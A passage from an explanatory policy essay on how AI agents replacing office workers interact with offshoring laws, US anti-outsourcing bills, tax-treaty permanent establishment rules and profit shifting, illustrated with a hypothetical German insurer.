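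Aguilar wants US regulators to hold technology companies responsible for these workers and suggests the EU's Platform Work Directive as a model. The directive makes it easier for people who work through digital platforms to count as employees, and it limits how much software may monitor and manage them. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. The directive would be an odd model for this purpose because it covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. A platform can avoid it by hiring in Nairobi instead.

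Workers may get more protection from courts in their own country. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya over their dismissal, even though a local contractor had employed them. If other courts follow, a company that buys labor abroad would be held to the legal standards of the country where the people work, but to no higher ones.

### Does strict employment law push work abroad?

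Companies seem to prefer countries where they can dismiss people easily. In *Do Foreign Investors Care about Labor Market Regulations?*, Javorcik and Spatareanu checked whether each of the 10,000 largest companies in Europe had set up a new subsidiary in any of 19 countries between 1998 and 2001. Removing incomplete records left 7,150 companies with 3,053 new foreign subsidiaries. They compared each company's choices with one another, so that its general tendency to invest abroad would not distort the result, and controlled for market size, wages, corporate tax, property rights and limits on foreign investment.

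They measured labor rules in five ways, including a 12-point index of dismissal rules on which Portugal scored 3 and Belgium 11. By all five measures, countries with more flexible rules had more investment. If a host country went from France's level of flexibility to the United Kingdom's, investment volume would be 12 to 26 percent higher, depending on the measure. The link was stronger for service companies, which spend a larger share of their money on workers.

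The study covers only 19 countries and a single period, so countries with flexible labor markets may have attracted investment for some other reason. It also measures where companies expanded, not where they moved jobs. In the regressions on location, higher wages in a country were associated with more investment. Javorcik and Spatareanu suggest that wages may reflect local purchasing power. If so, many of these subsidiaries probably served local customers and didn't replace workers at home.

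Later work has strengthened the case. William Olney found in 2013 that countries attracted more foreign investment after they weakened employment protection, and that more mobile kinds of investment responded most. He also found that countries undercut one another's rules. That same year, Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati found that a country's labor standards tended to fall when other countries' did, more through weaker enforcement than through changes in the law. The evidence on union rights is less clear, and most older studies found no consistent link between those rights and foreign investment.

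These studies, including Olney's, measure how companies react to the cost of employing and dismissing people. A company that uses AI agents instead doesn't have that cost, so a difference in dismissal law between Germany and India doesn't matter to it. Olney's result about mobile investment therefore doesn't extend to AI labor, even though AI labor is more mobile than any factory. Strict employment protection may well encourage companies to replace workers with AI, or to avoid hiring them in the first place, but it gives them no reason to host the AI in another country.

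### How much office work moved

Economists have overestimated the movement of office work before. In 2007 Alan Blinder estimated that companies could offshore between 22 and 29 percent of American jobs within a decade or two. He judged jobs by whether the worker had to be near a particular place or person, and whether the work could be delivered electronically with little loss of quality. By that test, a bookkeeper's job could be offshored but a child care worker's could not.

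Twelve years later the economist Adam Ozimek checked how these occupations had fared. Of the 26 that Blinder had rated highly offshorable, 15 had added jobs and 11 had lost them. All 26 together had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next group, which Blinder had rated offshorable, had gained more than 1.5 million jobs. These totals don't show how many jobs would have existed without offshoring, but they are far from the millions of losses that many people expected.

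Several things probably kept more work from moving abroad. Colleagues nine time zones apart answer each other's questions a day late. Much of what an experienced bookkeeper knows about a company isn't written down, so a replacement abroad has to learn it from her. Skilled workers in India also became more expensive as demand for them grew. Once work could be done outside the office, many American companies let their own employees do it from home.

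AI weakens some of these obstacles even for human workers. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an early translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that the same may now be happening to labor, which countries can trade more easily if language is no longer a barrier. An AI agent faces even fewer obstacles than a person with a translation tool, because it works at any hour and an identical copy can run in another country.

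But most of the savings from moving work have also disappeared. Companies offshored office work because a bookkeeper in Bangalore earned a fraction of what one in Ohio did. AI agents cost the same per token in either place, at least at the large providers' list prices. Blinder's estimate was too high even though a large wage gap encouraged offshoring, so the ease of moving AI work is weak evidence that companies will move it.

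### Call centers

Call centers are the best place to look for replacement and relocation happening together, since companies have moved this work abroad for decades and can now also give it to chatbots. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarterly readings and in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, and has since stalled or shrunk while other office work kept growing.

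By contrast, Philippine contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7 percent increase to 1.68 million, according to trade association figures cited in the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist JC Punongbayan. The association has still cut its 2028 target for the whole outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan reads the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic goal, because reaching the old target would have taken growth of 9.6 percent a year.

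Both sets of figures can be right. The association counts accountants and health care administrators as well as people who answer phones, and its figures stop in 2025, while Revelio's steepest fall came in the latest quarter. The Philippines could also be gaining work that other countries are losing. A company in Ohio that automates half of its calls may find it easier to send the other half to Manila than to send all of them. The insurer's ten supervisors would follow this pattern, but neither set of figures can confirm it because neither tracks where a particular job went.

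AI also helps people who keep their jobs. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Cheaper service might bring in more clients, or call center operators might need fewer workers to serve the same number of clients. The operators seem to expect to need fewer workers. TP, one of the largest, wants to save 150 to 170 million euros a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

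Former call center workers often do badly. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8 percent of those who moved reached technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. A Manila worker's severance depends on Philippine law, wherever the chatbot that took over her calls is running.

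### Bills against offshoring

American lawmakers have proposed several measures against sending office work abroad. Most were written with human workers in mind, so it isn't obvious which would apply to an AI agent on a foreign server. The examples below use a hypothetical American version of the insurer, with 200 claims handlers in Ohio, policyholders across the United States and agents that cost $2 million a year.

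The HIRE Act, which Republican Senator Bernie Moreno introduced in 2025, would put a 25 percent tax on "outsourcing payments", meaning fees, royalties or other payments from an American business to a foreign person for labor or services that directly or indirectly benefit consumers in the United States. The business also could not deduct these payments from its taxable income. On a $2 million payment to a foreign developer, the twin would owe $500,000 in tax and lose a deduction worth $420,000 at the 21 percent federal corporate rate. The total of $920,000 is 46 percent of the payment, but less than a tenth of the $10 million the twin saves by replacing its staff.

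The tax would depend on who receives the money and where the consumers are, not directly on where the servers are. The twin would pay it on agents bought from a French developer that ran them in Virginia, but not on agents bought from an American developer that ran them in Mumbai. The American developer might owe the tax itself if it paid an Indian subsidiary to run the machines, but if it owned the data center directly, it would make no payment to a foreign person for that work. The Treasury could write rules against avoidance through related companies, which would probably have to deal with this case first. An open-weight model on the twin's own machines abroad would be even harder to tax, since the twin would be paying mainly for electricity and a building.

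Under the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a bipartisan Senate bill, an employer with at least 50 call center employees would have to notify the Department of Labor 120 days before moving 30 percent or more of a call center's volume abroad, or face a penalty of up to $10,000 a day. An employer that made such a move would go on a public list for up to five years and lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. The bill would also keep call center work under federal contracts in the United States.

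Suppose the twin hands its call center to an AI supplier that runs its agents in Mumbai. The bill covers work that a company transfers to "another entity who will perform that work outside of the United States", which arguably includes this supplier. If the agents run in Virginia, the twin stays off the list although the same 200 people lose their jobs. If the twin moved the agents from Virginia to Mumbai a year later, the bill would probably not apply, because it defines a call center as an operation in which *employees* answer calls. Even a listed company could easily get off the list by amending its contract to require that all employees who do the work be in the United States, since a contract for AI agents may involve no employees at all.

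The second part would apply to the twin in every version of the example. Any business that uses AI for customer service would have to disclose this at the start of a call or message and, if the customer asked, immediately transfer her to a human in the United States. The duty would apply because the customer is in the country, wherever the model runs. It would also give the twin a reason to keep some staff in Ohio, which a duty based on the server's location could not do.

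Neither bill is close to becoming law. McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025) reports that senators blocked an attempt to pass the tax by unanimous consent. Moreno's bill then went to the Senate Finance Committee in October 2025, and PolicySoup's *HIRE Act* shows no further step. The call center bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2025, and the U.S. House's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) followed in August. HRD found no recorded vote on either measure by mid-2026. In October the Communications Workers of America, a union, was still campaigning for the call center bill in *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*, an episode of the America's Work Force Union Podcast. According to the union, Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws, and two bills are pending in Michigan. Both federal bills will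 lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends.

In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, asked for comments on proposals to bring call center jobs back, including a requirement that call takers be proficient in American Standard English (FCC, 2026). Other proposals include caps on the use of offshore call centers, disclosure on each call and a right to a transfer, according to the law firm Steptoe. The agency can't regulate the offshore operators directly (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service*, 2026), so it would have to act through the communications companies that use them.

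Rules like these might speed up the replacement of workers. The National Retail Federation warned, in comments reported by Contact Center Pipeline, that the FCC's proposals could leave fewer American call center jobs because companies would automate sooner. The federation represents employers who would bear the costs, so it has an interest in making this argument. But limiting offshore staff does give companies a reason to automate, because it makes human labor more expensive without changing the price of an AI agent. Punongbayan adds that the prospect of restrictions alone could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines, which would be easy to mistake for an effect of AI.

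Laws on reporting layoffs also ignore location. The federal WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whatever the cause. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing notices under state law whether automation, including AI, contributed. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report AI-related job losses and positions left unfilled because of AI to the Department of Labor every quarter. The call center bill contains a narrower version, a single report on federal call center work that would include jobs lost to AI.

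| Measure | What brings it into play | Would it reach an agent hosted abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| HIRE Act (bill) | Payment to a foreign person for services to US consumers | Only if the money goes to a foreign person |
| Call center bill, offshoring list | Call center work that moves out of the United States | Arguably, if the agents replace US staff directly; probably not if they move later |
| Call center bill, AI disclosure | Use of AI to serve US customers | Yes |
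| FCC proposals | Offshore call centers that serve communications companies | Doubtful, since a language test is meant for human call takers |
| WARN Act and New York's form (in force) | Mass layoffs of workers in the United States or New York | Yes, if the agent's arrival leads to such a layoff |

The layoff laws rely on employers to report the cause honestly, but a company can describe the same 200 dismissals as restructuring. The laws also apply to dismissals, so a company that shrinks without forced redundancies, as Ergo plans to, may have nothing to file. Of these measures, only the Hawley and Warner bill would require employers to report jobs they left unfilled.

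## Where the profit from an AI agent's work is taxed

Moving the insurer's AI agents to another country changes nothing under employment law, but it can change which country may tax the profit they bring in. Under most tax treaties, a country can sometimes tax part of a company's profit because the company owns a server there. That part is usually small, and a developer that rents servers instead of owning them can normally avoid the tax.

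Germany taxes the insurer's profit wherever the agents run, because the insurer is a German resident company. If it keeps its yearly saving of 10 million euros instead of lowering its premiums, it pays about 3 million euros more in German tax, at a combined corporate rate of roughly 30 percent. Suppose that, of the 2 million euros the insurer pays the US developer, 1.5 million covers the developer's costs and 500,000 is profit (invented, like all the figures in this example). Germany and the United States could both want to tax that 500,000.

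### Why a foreign firm needs a permanent establishment

Tax treaties between pairs of countries settle such conflicts. Most follow the Model Tax Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and tax authorities use the OECD's Commentary to interpret them. Under the model, a company pays tax on its business profit in its home country. Another country may tax that profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, and then only the part attributable to the establishment.

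Vazquez's *Unpacking the Home Office Permanent Establishment Guidance* gives the usual reasons for this threshold. A firm with a lasting presence in a country benefits from its infrastructure and services, so it should help pay for them. Taxing firms with a smaller presence would cost them and the tax office more than it is worth. Both reasons are easier to accept when a company can't do much business in a country without being there.

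Treaties already make exceptions to the threshold. The final report of an advisory group that the OECD set up in 1999 to study online commerce lists several. Some treaties let a country tax the profit from insuring risks there, and some let it tax a service provider that is present for more than 183 days in twelve months. Neither exception would let Germany tax the developer's profit, because the developer doesn't sell insurance and need never send anyone to Germany.

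A firm can acquire a permanent establishment through a fixed place of business. The firm must have a place at its disposal, such as an office or a workshop, and carry on its business through it. The place must remain in one location, usually for at least six months. A place that the firm uses only for preparatory or auxiliary work doesn't count.

A firm can also acquire a permanent establishment in a country through a person who acts for it there and habitually concludes contracts. Since 2017 the OECD model treaty has also covered a person who plays the principal role in winning contracts that the firm routinely approves. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *No Need to Reboot*, note that the US model treaty leaves out this extension. The treaty between Germany and the United States also keeps the older wording.

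An AI agent can't create an establishment by concluding contracts, because the model defines a person as an individual, a company or another body of persons. The Commentary already draws this conclusion for websites, and Plowgian and colleagues, who are tax advisers at KPMG, extend it to AI agents. The insurer's claims agents wouldn't create an establishment even if the law treated them as persons, since they settle claims for the insurer and sign nothing for the developer. The definition matters for sales agents. If the developer employed a woman in Cologne to sign up German insurers on its behalf, Germany could tax the profit from her work, but it can't if an AI agent negotiates and signs the same contracts.

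### What the OECD decided about servers

Online shops raised the server question first. After publishing drafts in 1999 and 2000, the OECD (2001) announced that its members had agreed on an interpretation, which still stands in the Commentary:

1. A website consists of software and data. It has no physical location, so it can't be a place of business.
2. A firm that puts its website on a hosting company's server normally doesn't acquire a place of business there, because the server isn't at its disposal. This is true even if the firm chose the particular server and its location.
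3. The hosting company isn't normally the firm's agent either. It has no authority to sign contracts for the firm, and it hosts many other customers in the ordinary course of its own business.
4. A server that the firm owns or leases, and also operates, can be a permanent establishment. It must stay in one place long enough to be fixed, and it must do work that is a core part of the firm's business. Nobody from the firm has to be there.

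A trained model is also software and data, so the same reasoning applies to the files that the developer keeps on a cloud company's machines. Selecting Frankfurt in the region setting, as the insurer or developer does, is the kind of choice that the Commentary disregards. A server that runs the model for paying customers clearly does core work, because running the model is what the developer sells, whereas a server that only displayed the developer's price list would not.

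Renting computing capacity can amount to leasing the servers. If the developer reserves a hall of chips in Frankfurt for five years, decides alone what runs on them, and sends its own engineers to maintain them, it might have the servers at its disposal even though a cloud company owns the building. Plowgian and colleagues consider arrangements that go this far uncommon.

The United Kingdom disagrees with the OECD's Commentary about servers that a firm owns, and has recorded its dissent there. In *INTM264700*, a page of its International Manual, the British tax authority HMRC takes the view that a server can't by itself be a permanent establishment of a business that sells through a website on it, whether the business owns the server, rents it or has it at its disposal in some other way. A companion page, *INTM266100*, describes how online commerce strains the old definition when equipment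 stands in one country and the firm has no active staff there. The manual discusses websites and doesn't mention AI, but it would be odd if a server running an AI model counted as a permanent establishment when one running a shop did not.

The two countries in the example that follows, the United Kingdom and Germany, are both revising their rules on permanent establishments. The United Kingdom is aligning its rules with the OECD's newer standard, and Germany is modernizing its definition, according to *Rethinking Permanent Establishments in an Era of Tax Transparency* (Cotroneo, Di Gialluca and colleagues, 2026). The British revision could reopen the question of whether a server counts as a permanent establishment.

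### One developer, three sets of servers

Suppose the machines that run the insurer's agents cost 600,000 euros a year, and a company that only operated them for someone else would earn a 10 percent markup, or 60,000 euros.

| Where the agents run | Does the developer have an establishment there? | Who may tax what |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud in Germany | No | The US taxes the developer's 500,000. Germany taxes the 60,000 that the cloud company's German subsidiary earns. |
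| The developer's own servers in Germany | Probably | Under the OECD approach, Germany may tax about 60,000 of the 500,000. Under its own rules for unstaffed sites, it taxes nothing. |
| The developer's own servers in the United Kingdom | No, in the British view | The US taxes the whole 500,000. |

Germany would get so little even where there is an establishment because treaties divide profit according to what each part of a business does, owns and risks. In the typical corporate group that Plowgian and colleagues describe, the data center company's employees maintain the hardware and guard the building, while the parent decides where to build, bears the risk that the chips stand idle, and owns or licenses the model. The parent therefore keeps most of the profit, and the local company receives a markup on its costs. Plowgian and colleagues argue that even the benefit of cheap local electricity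 should go to the parent, or to the landowner who can charge more for the site. They also report that tax authorities are already challenging how little profit data centers earn. India's safe harbor for data centers limits such disputes there.

The German entry in the table comes from an unusual rule that assigns the profit of an establishment without staff to the country where the people in charge of it live (Blumers and Kahle, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Unstaffed PEs*). The other OECD members let the country where the establishment is located tax the profit. If the developer's engineers run the Frankfurt servers from California, Germany therefore gives up its 60,000. The United States taxes American companies on this money anyway. But a developer from a country that exempts the profit of foreign establishments could pay no tax on it in either country.

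The same rule could lead to the insurer being taxed twice if it moved its agents abroad to its own machines. If it bought servers in Mumbai to run an open-weight model and managed them from Cologne, India could treat the servers as an establishment and tax the profit from them. Germany would assign the same profit to the managers in Cologne and tax it too. The insurer could avoid this by renting capacity in Mumbai instead.

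Profit tax therefore gives the developer little reason to move its servers. If it owned machines in Germany and Germany taxed them the way other countries do, it would owe about 18,000 euros a year there and could probably deduct much of that from its US tax bill. So S, in the formula for when a move pays, is at most 18,000 euros on a contract worth 2 million. The developer might gain far more by signing the contract through a subsidiary in a low-tax country, though the global minimum tax limits what large groups can save this way, as the next section explains.

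### A person at a kitchen table

The rules for people changed in November 2025, when the OECD (2025) updated the Commentary to clarify when an employee's home can count as a place of business for her employer. Under the 2017 guidance, it mattered whether the employer required her to work from home. Vazquez argues that this let companies choose whether to have an establishment, because they could easily arrange the paperwork either way.

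Under the new guidance, a home normally doesn't count if the employee spends less than half of her working time there over any twelve months. If she spends more, it matters whether the employer has a commercial reason for her to be in that country. Loyens & Loeff's *Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* explains that neither saving office costs nor keeping an employee who would otherwise leave is enough.

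Ross Martin's *OECD Model Tax Convention updated* summarizes two of the OECD's five examples of whether an employee's home is a permanent establishment. In one, the employee works from home 60 percent of the time and only occasionally visits clients, and the home is not a permanent establishment. In the other, the employee works almost entirely from home to serve clients in other time zones in real time, and the home probably is one.

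Suppose the US developer employs a support engineer who lives in Cologne. She works from home 80 percent of the time, answering questions from German insurers while her colleagues in California are asleep. By the OECD's reasoning, the developer probably has a permanent establishment in her home. If it replaces her with an AI agent that answers the same questions from a rented server in Frankfurt, it no longer has one.

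In Germany, an employee's home may not count as the employer's permanent establishment. According to Vazquez, German practice before the OECD's 2025 update required the employer to have a permanent and undisputed right to use the home. EY's *OECD 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025) notes that countries differ on whether a new Commentary affects treaties they signed earlier. Vazquez thinks the OECD presented a change in policy as a clarification, and a change would be harder to apply to old treaties.

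The tax on the profit from the engineer's work in her kitchen is small. If she costs the developer 90,000 euros a year and a 10 percent markup is appropriate for her work, Germany collects about 2,700 euros a year from the developer. The developer also has to register, keep accounts for the kitchen and file a return, which may well cost it more than the tax. Germany loses much more when it stops collecting her wage tax and social contributions.

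The update doesn't cover employees who conclude contracts from home. Baker McKenzie's *OECD issues 2025 update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025) reports that the OECD asked for comments by December 22, 2025, on that question and on how to attribute profit. Business groups responded by asking for clearer guidance on how much activity in a country creates a permanent establishment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Pressed for More Guidance on Permanent Establishment Rules* (2026).

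### Should an AI agent count?

Tax lawyers disagree about whether treaties should treat an AI agent as a permanent establishment. In the May 18 cover article of the trade journal Tax Notes International (2026), Lucas Gribinski argues that Article 5 of the model treaty, which defines a permanent establishment, fails for autonomous AI. Lucas de Lima Carvalho discusses agentic AI as a permanent establishment in the same issue. Plowgian and colleagues summarize his 2024 argument that an agent's economic activity can connect it so closely to a country that the country should be able to tax the income.

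In *Rethinking the Nexus Rules in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Business Models*, Nyamongo, a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, argues that the definition may be flawed because it assumes that people do business at a fixed place. An autonomous system can deal with customers in many countries without either, so its income may not be traceable to a person working in a particular place. The customers' countries then collect too little tax. Nyamongo distinguishes AI that acts without human review from AI that people use as a tool, and doubts that the existing proposals for taxing digital companies fit either kind well.

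A treaty rule that relied on this distinction would be easy to avoid. In the insurer's office, ten supervisors approve the payouts, so its agents would probably count as tools. A firm whose agents worked alone could hire someone to click "approve" on everything they produced.

Other scholars would give AI a legal identity of its own. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes legal personhood for AI programs, with each program in a separate company. The main aim is to use tax to limit the harm autonomous AI might do, but the proposal would also supply the "person" that the treaty rule on contracts now lacks. *The International Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* (Kluwer Tax Blog, 2019) would give an autonomous system its own tax residence, starting with its primary place of business. Under either proposal, the owner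 could try to choose a favorable country, as owners of ordinary companies do.

Plowgian and colleagues reply that the existing rules already work. They point out that an establishment for AI agents would only tax income that another country already taxes, moving the right to tax it from the country where a company developed the agent to the country where someone uses it. They think the first country has the better claim, since it paid for the schools and infrastructure that made the agent possible and would have less reason to invest if it lost the revenue.

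Treating an AI agent as a taxable establishment raises practical problems. It is unclear why an agent that books a holiday should create an establishment if one that only recommends the holiday does not. The model's developer, the company that built the travel service on it, the cloud company and the traveler all contribute to the booking, so a tax treaty would have to specify whose establishment the agent is. A developer that charges the travel company a flat fee earns nothing from any one booking, so there may be no profit to attribute. And because an agent has no physical location, its owner could move it to a country without such a rule.

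The last objection is strong only if the rule depends on the location of the agent's server rather than its customers. Germany could define the establishment by the location of the policyholders whose claims the agent settles, and the developer could not move them. It seems harder to decide whose establishment it is. In the insurer's case, the agent works for a German company, which already pays German tax on what it gains from the agent's work.

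How much Germany gains depends on the developer's price, though. Suppose the developer raises its fee from 2 million to 8 million euros once the claims handlers have gone and the insurer has no easy alternative. The insurer's yearly saving falls from 10 million to 4 million, and the German tax on it falls from 3 million to 1.2 million. The developer's profit rises by 6 million, which the United States taxes, even though no server has moved. Seen this way, the two sides disagree mainly about which country should tax the profit when a few developers can charge high prices, and the existing rules can't settle that. Competition from open-weight models would also help Germany by keeping more of the profit with the insurer.

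### Taxing the payment instead

Some governments are trying to tax AI fees without having to show that the developer has an establishment in their country. Many treaties let a country tax royalties, which are payments for using things such as patents, copyrights and secret know-how. The country takes a percentage of the whole payment, usually by making the customer withhold it. If the insurer's fee were a royalty, the tax would depend on the insurer being in Germany and not on where the developer's servers are. Germany has given up taxing royalties under its treaty with the United States, so the argument matters more elsewhere.

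Plowgian and colleagues know of governments that already argue that the customer is paying for know-how, and think those governments are wrong. A customer who buys know-how learns something it can then use on its own. The insurer receives finished claims decisions, and the model stays on the provider's machines, even if the provider has adapted a copy to the insurer's data. Plowgian and colleagues seem right about customers. They concede more risk where a developer hands its model to a cloud company that then sells access to it. The cloud company receives the file of weights, which a tax office could call a secret formula. The company could answer that it runs the file but cannot learn anything from it.

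Australia's tax office said in 2024 that it was exploring a withholding tax on payments to cloud providers. Courts may resist such taxes. A Polish court again limited withholding tax on hosting services, according to the May 18 issue of Tax Notes International.

### How the United States locates cloud income

A developer that pays tax abroad usually wants to subtract that tax from its US tax. The United States allows this only up to the US tax on the developer's foreign-source income, so it needs a rule for where income from an AI service arises. Under the older rule, income arises where the company performs the service. A federal appeals court applied this rule in 1942 to a radio station in Piedras Negras, Mexico, that broadcast to American listeners and earned most of its money from American advertisers. The court held that the income was foreign because the station's labor and capital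 were in Mexico.

Final regulations of January 2025 confirm that remote access to computing counts as a service. Plowgian and colleagues expect this to cover ordinary use of an AI model, with the income arising where the provider's assets and staff are. But the older rule doesn't specify how to weigh engineers in California against chips in Frankfurt.

The US Treasury proposed a formula for this in the same month. It adds up three amounts that the company spends on providing the service:

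- an intangible property factor, mainly research spending and payments for licensed technology
- a personnel factor, the pay of staff who directly help to provide the service
- a tangible property factor, the depreciation or rent of equipment such as servers

The share of the total that belongs to the United States is the share of the income that arises there.

Suppose the developer spends 800,000 euros on research and 100,000 on technicians for the insurer's contract, all in California, and 300,000 on its own servers in Frankfurt. The United States accounts for 900,000 of the 1.2 million total, or 75 percent, so 1.5 million of the 2 million euro fee is US income and 500,000 is foreign. If the developer moved the servers to Virginia, the whole fee would be US income. If it instead moved all the research to London, another two-thirds of the fee would be foreign, in addition to the quarter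 from the Frankfurt servers.

Suppose the customer's country did withhold 10 percent of the fee, or 200,000 euros. If costs are spread in the same proportions as income, a quarter of the developer's 500,000 euro profit is foreign. At the 21 percent US rate, the developer could subtract only 26,250 euros of the withheld tax from its US tax, unless it had other foreign income that bore little tax. With its servers in Virginia, it could subtract nothing. An American developer that expects withholding taxes abroad would therefore have a tax reason to put some servers outside the United States, though the formula gives it a better reason to move researchers.

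The formula has no legal force until the Treasury finalizes it. Plowgian and colleagues still applied the older rule in March 2026.

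## Tax havens and the requirement of real activity

The developer would owe Germany at most 18,000 euros a year on servers it ran there, but a company can save much more by choosing which subsidiary earns the profit. Suppose the insurer sets up a subsidiary in a country without corporate tax. The subsidiary buys the AI agents for 2 million euros a year and charges the insurer 12 million to settle its claims, as much as the old payroll (all figures are invented). The 10 million euros that the insurer saved by replacing its staff now appear as the subsidiary's profit, and the group pays about 3 million euros less tax in Germany. Neither the agents running in Frankfurt nor the ten supervisors approving payouts in Cologne have to move.

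Economists call this profit shifting. Governments try to limit it mainly by requiring firms to have real activity where they report profit. AI labor makes that requirement harder to apply because it replaces most of a firm's staff and may make some of its decisions.

### How a group moves its profit

The insurer's subsidiary uses an internal price, the price that one company in a group charges another. A group can also move intellectual property. For example, the US developer could sell the European rights to its model to an Irish subsidiary before the model earns much, and the subsidiary would then collect the fees from European customers. A group can also use internal loans. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country lends to a German one, the German company deducts the interest from its taxable profit, and the lender pays little tax on that interest.

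Tax offices check all of these against the arm's length principle, under which companies in a group must charge each other what unrelated companies would. An independent contractor that bought the agents for 2 million euros might add 10 percent and charge 2.2 million, leaving only 200,000 euros of profit in the tax haven. The insurer could reply that contractors with human staff still charge close to 12 million. Both sides will have evidence for their price until the market price of claims handling settles. Intellectual property is harder to price because a developer doesn't normally sell its best model to an unrelated company, so there may be no comparable sale.

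### Profit without workers

Because companies don't publish how much profit they shift, *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates it by comparing the profit per dollar of wages at foreign-owned and local firms in tax havens. In Ireland in 2015, foreign firms booked about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, and local firms about 50 cents. The paper assumes that the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting. If foreign firms paid $1 billion in wages and booked $8 billion in profit, this method would therefore count $7.5 billion of the profit as shifted.

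Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $616 billion into tax havens in 2015, or 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries. They calculate that foreign firms' heavier use of machinery could explain at most a tenth of the gap in profitability between foreign and local firms in havens. A separate estimate, based on unusually large royalties, fees and interest flowing into havens, came to $649 billion. Other researchers have argued that US data on foreign affiliates count some profits twice and that correcting for this lowers the estimates considerably. Tørsløv and colleagues reply that their measure of profit excludes the double-counted income. The exact share is uncertain, but a gap of this size is hard to explain without profit shifting.

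US companies have moved much more profit than staff to tax havens. In 2015 their affiliates in havens made profits equal to 346 percent of wages, compared with 46 percent for affiliates elsewhere. In the 1960s and 1970s the two groups were equally profitable. Research doesn't explain the difference, since only 8 percent of the research workers in US companies' foreign affiliates were in havens in 2014.

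The newest figures come from Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*. They estimate that companies shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34 percent of foreign profits, and that this cost governments 7.6 percent of their corporate tax revenue. Ireland received the most, at $184 billion, followed by the Netherlands and Singapore. The small decline since 2015 is entirely due to American companies. The share of foreign profits they shifted fell from more than half in 2018, just after the United States cut its corporate tax rate and began taxing some foreign income at a minimum rate, to 41 percent in 2023. The share for companies from other countries rose from 27 to 31 percent over the same years. The global minimum tax began in 2024, so these figures don't show its effects.

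Automation will make such estimates less reliable, because they treat wages as a measure of real activity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the insurer had a total payroll of 40 million euros and a profit of 16 million, or 40 percent of wages, before it replaced its claims handlers. Afterwards it has a payroll of 28 million and a profit of 26 million, or 93 percent of wages, although it has shifted no profit abroad. If local and foreign firms automate at the same speed, the comparison between them still works. If the multinationals automate first, an economist using this method would mistake part of their savings for shifted profit.

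### When jobs did move

Real activity sometimes responds to tax changes. *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* (Suárez Serrato 2018) studies a US tax break that practically exempted the income of American companies' affiliates in Puerto Rico. A drug company could develop a patent on the mainland, deduct the research costs there and assign the patent to its Puerto Rican affiliate, which collected the royalties untaxed. Congress phased out the break between the mid-1990s and 2006, raising the affected companies' effective tax rate by about 5 percentage points.

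Suárez Serrato compared these companies with similar ones that had not used the break. The affected companies cut their worldwide investment by 10 percent and their mainland US employment by 6.7 percent, and moved a larger share of their investment abroad. The break had let a company book part of the profit from a factory in Ohio, for example, in Puerto Rico, which lowered the tax on the factory. Ending the break therefore made the factory more expensive. Counties with many affected businesses had slower job growth for 15 years. He estimates that each layoff at an affected company led to the loss of almost four more jobs nearby.

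Puerto Rico was unusual because companies could bring their profits home at once without paying tax on them, and the affected companies didn't expand in other havens afterwards. Closing another haven could therefore have a smaller effect. The order in which companies respond probably applies beyond Puerto Rico. Suárez Serrato draws on the economist Joel Slemrod, who argued that companies change their accounts first and move real production only when accounting no longer works. Production comes last because it is expensive to move. Moving an AI agent to another country can cost a provider almost nothing, so a company that has to show some real activity in a low-tax country might send its agents there long before it would have sent its staff.

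### Profit follows the people who decide

In 2015 the OECD rewrote its guidelines on prices between companies in the same group so that profit would be reported where the work behind it is done. One target was the "cash box", a subsidiary with plenty of money and hardly any staff. According to EY (2015), the new guidelines allow a cash box that can't control the risks of what it funds to earn no more than a risk-free return.

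In a hypothetical case, an island subsidiary pays 100 million euros for research that a team in Munich plans and carries out, and the result earns 30 million a year. If safe government bonds pay 3 percent, the subsidiary may keep 3 million, and the other 27 million goes to the companies whose staff chose the project and could have stopped it. Similarly, the legal owner of a patent, software or another intangible keeps the profit only to the extent that it also develops, improves, maintains, protects and exploits the intangible, or properly pays others in the group to do so.

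Tax havens now have their own rules requiring real activity. According to Plus' *The enactment of economic substance legislation*, the Cayman Islands, which have no corporate income tax, require companies in certain lines of business to spend an adequate amount locally, have premises there and employ an "adequate number of full-time and qualified employees physically present" in the islands. A company that only holds shares faces a lighter test, which its registered office provider can meet for it.

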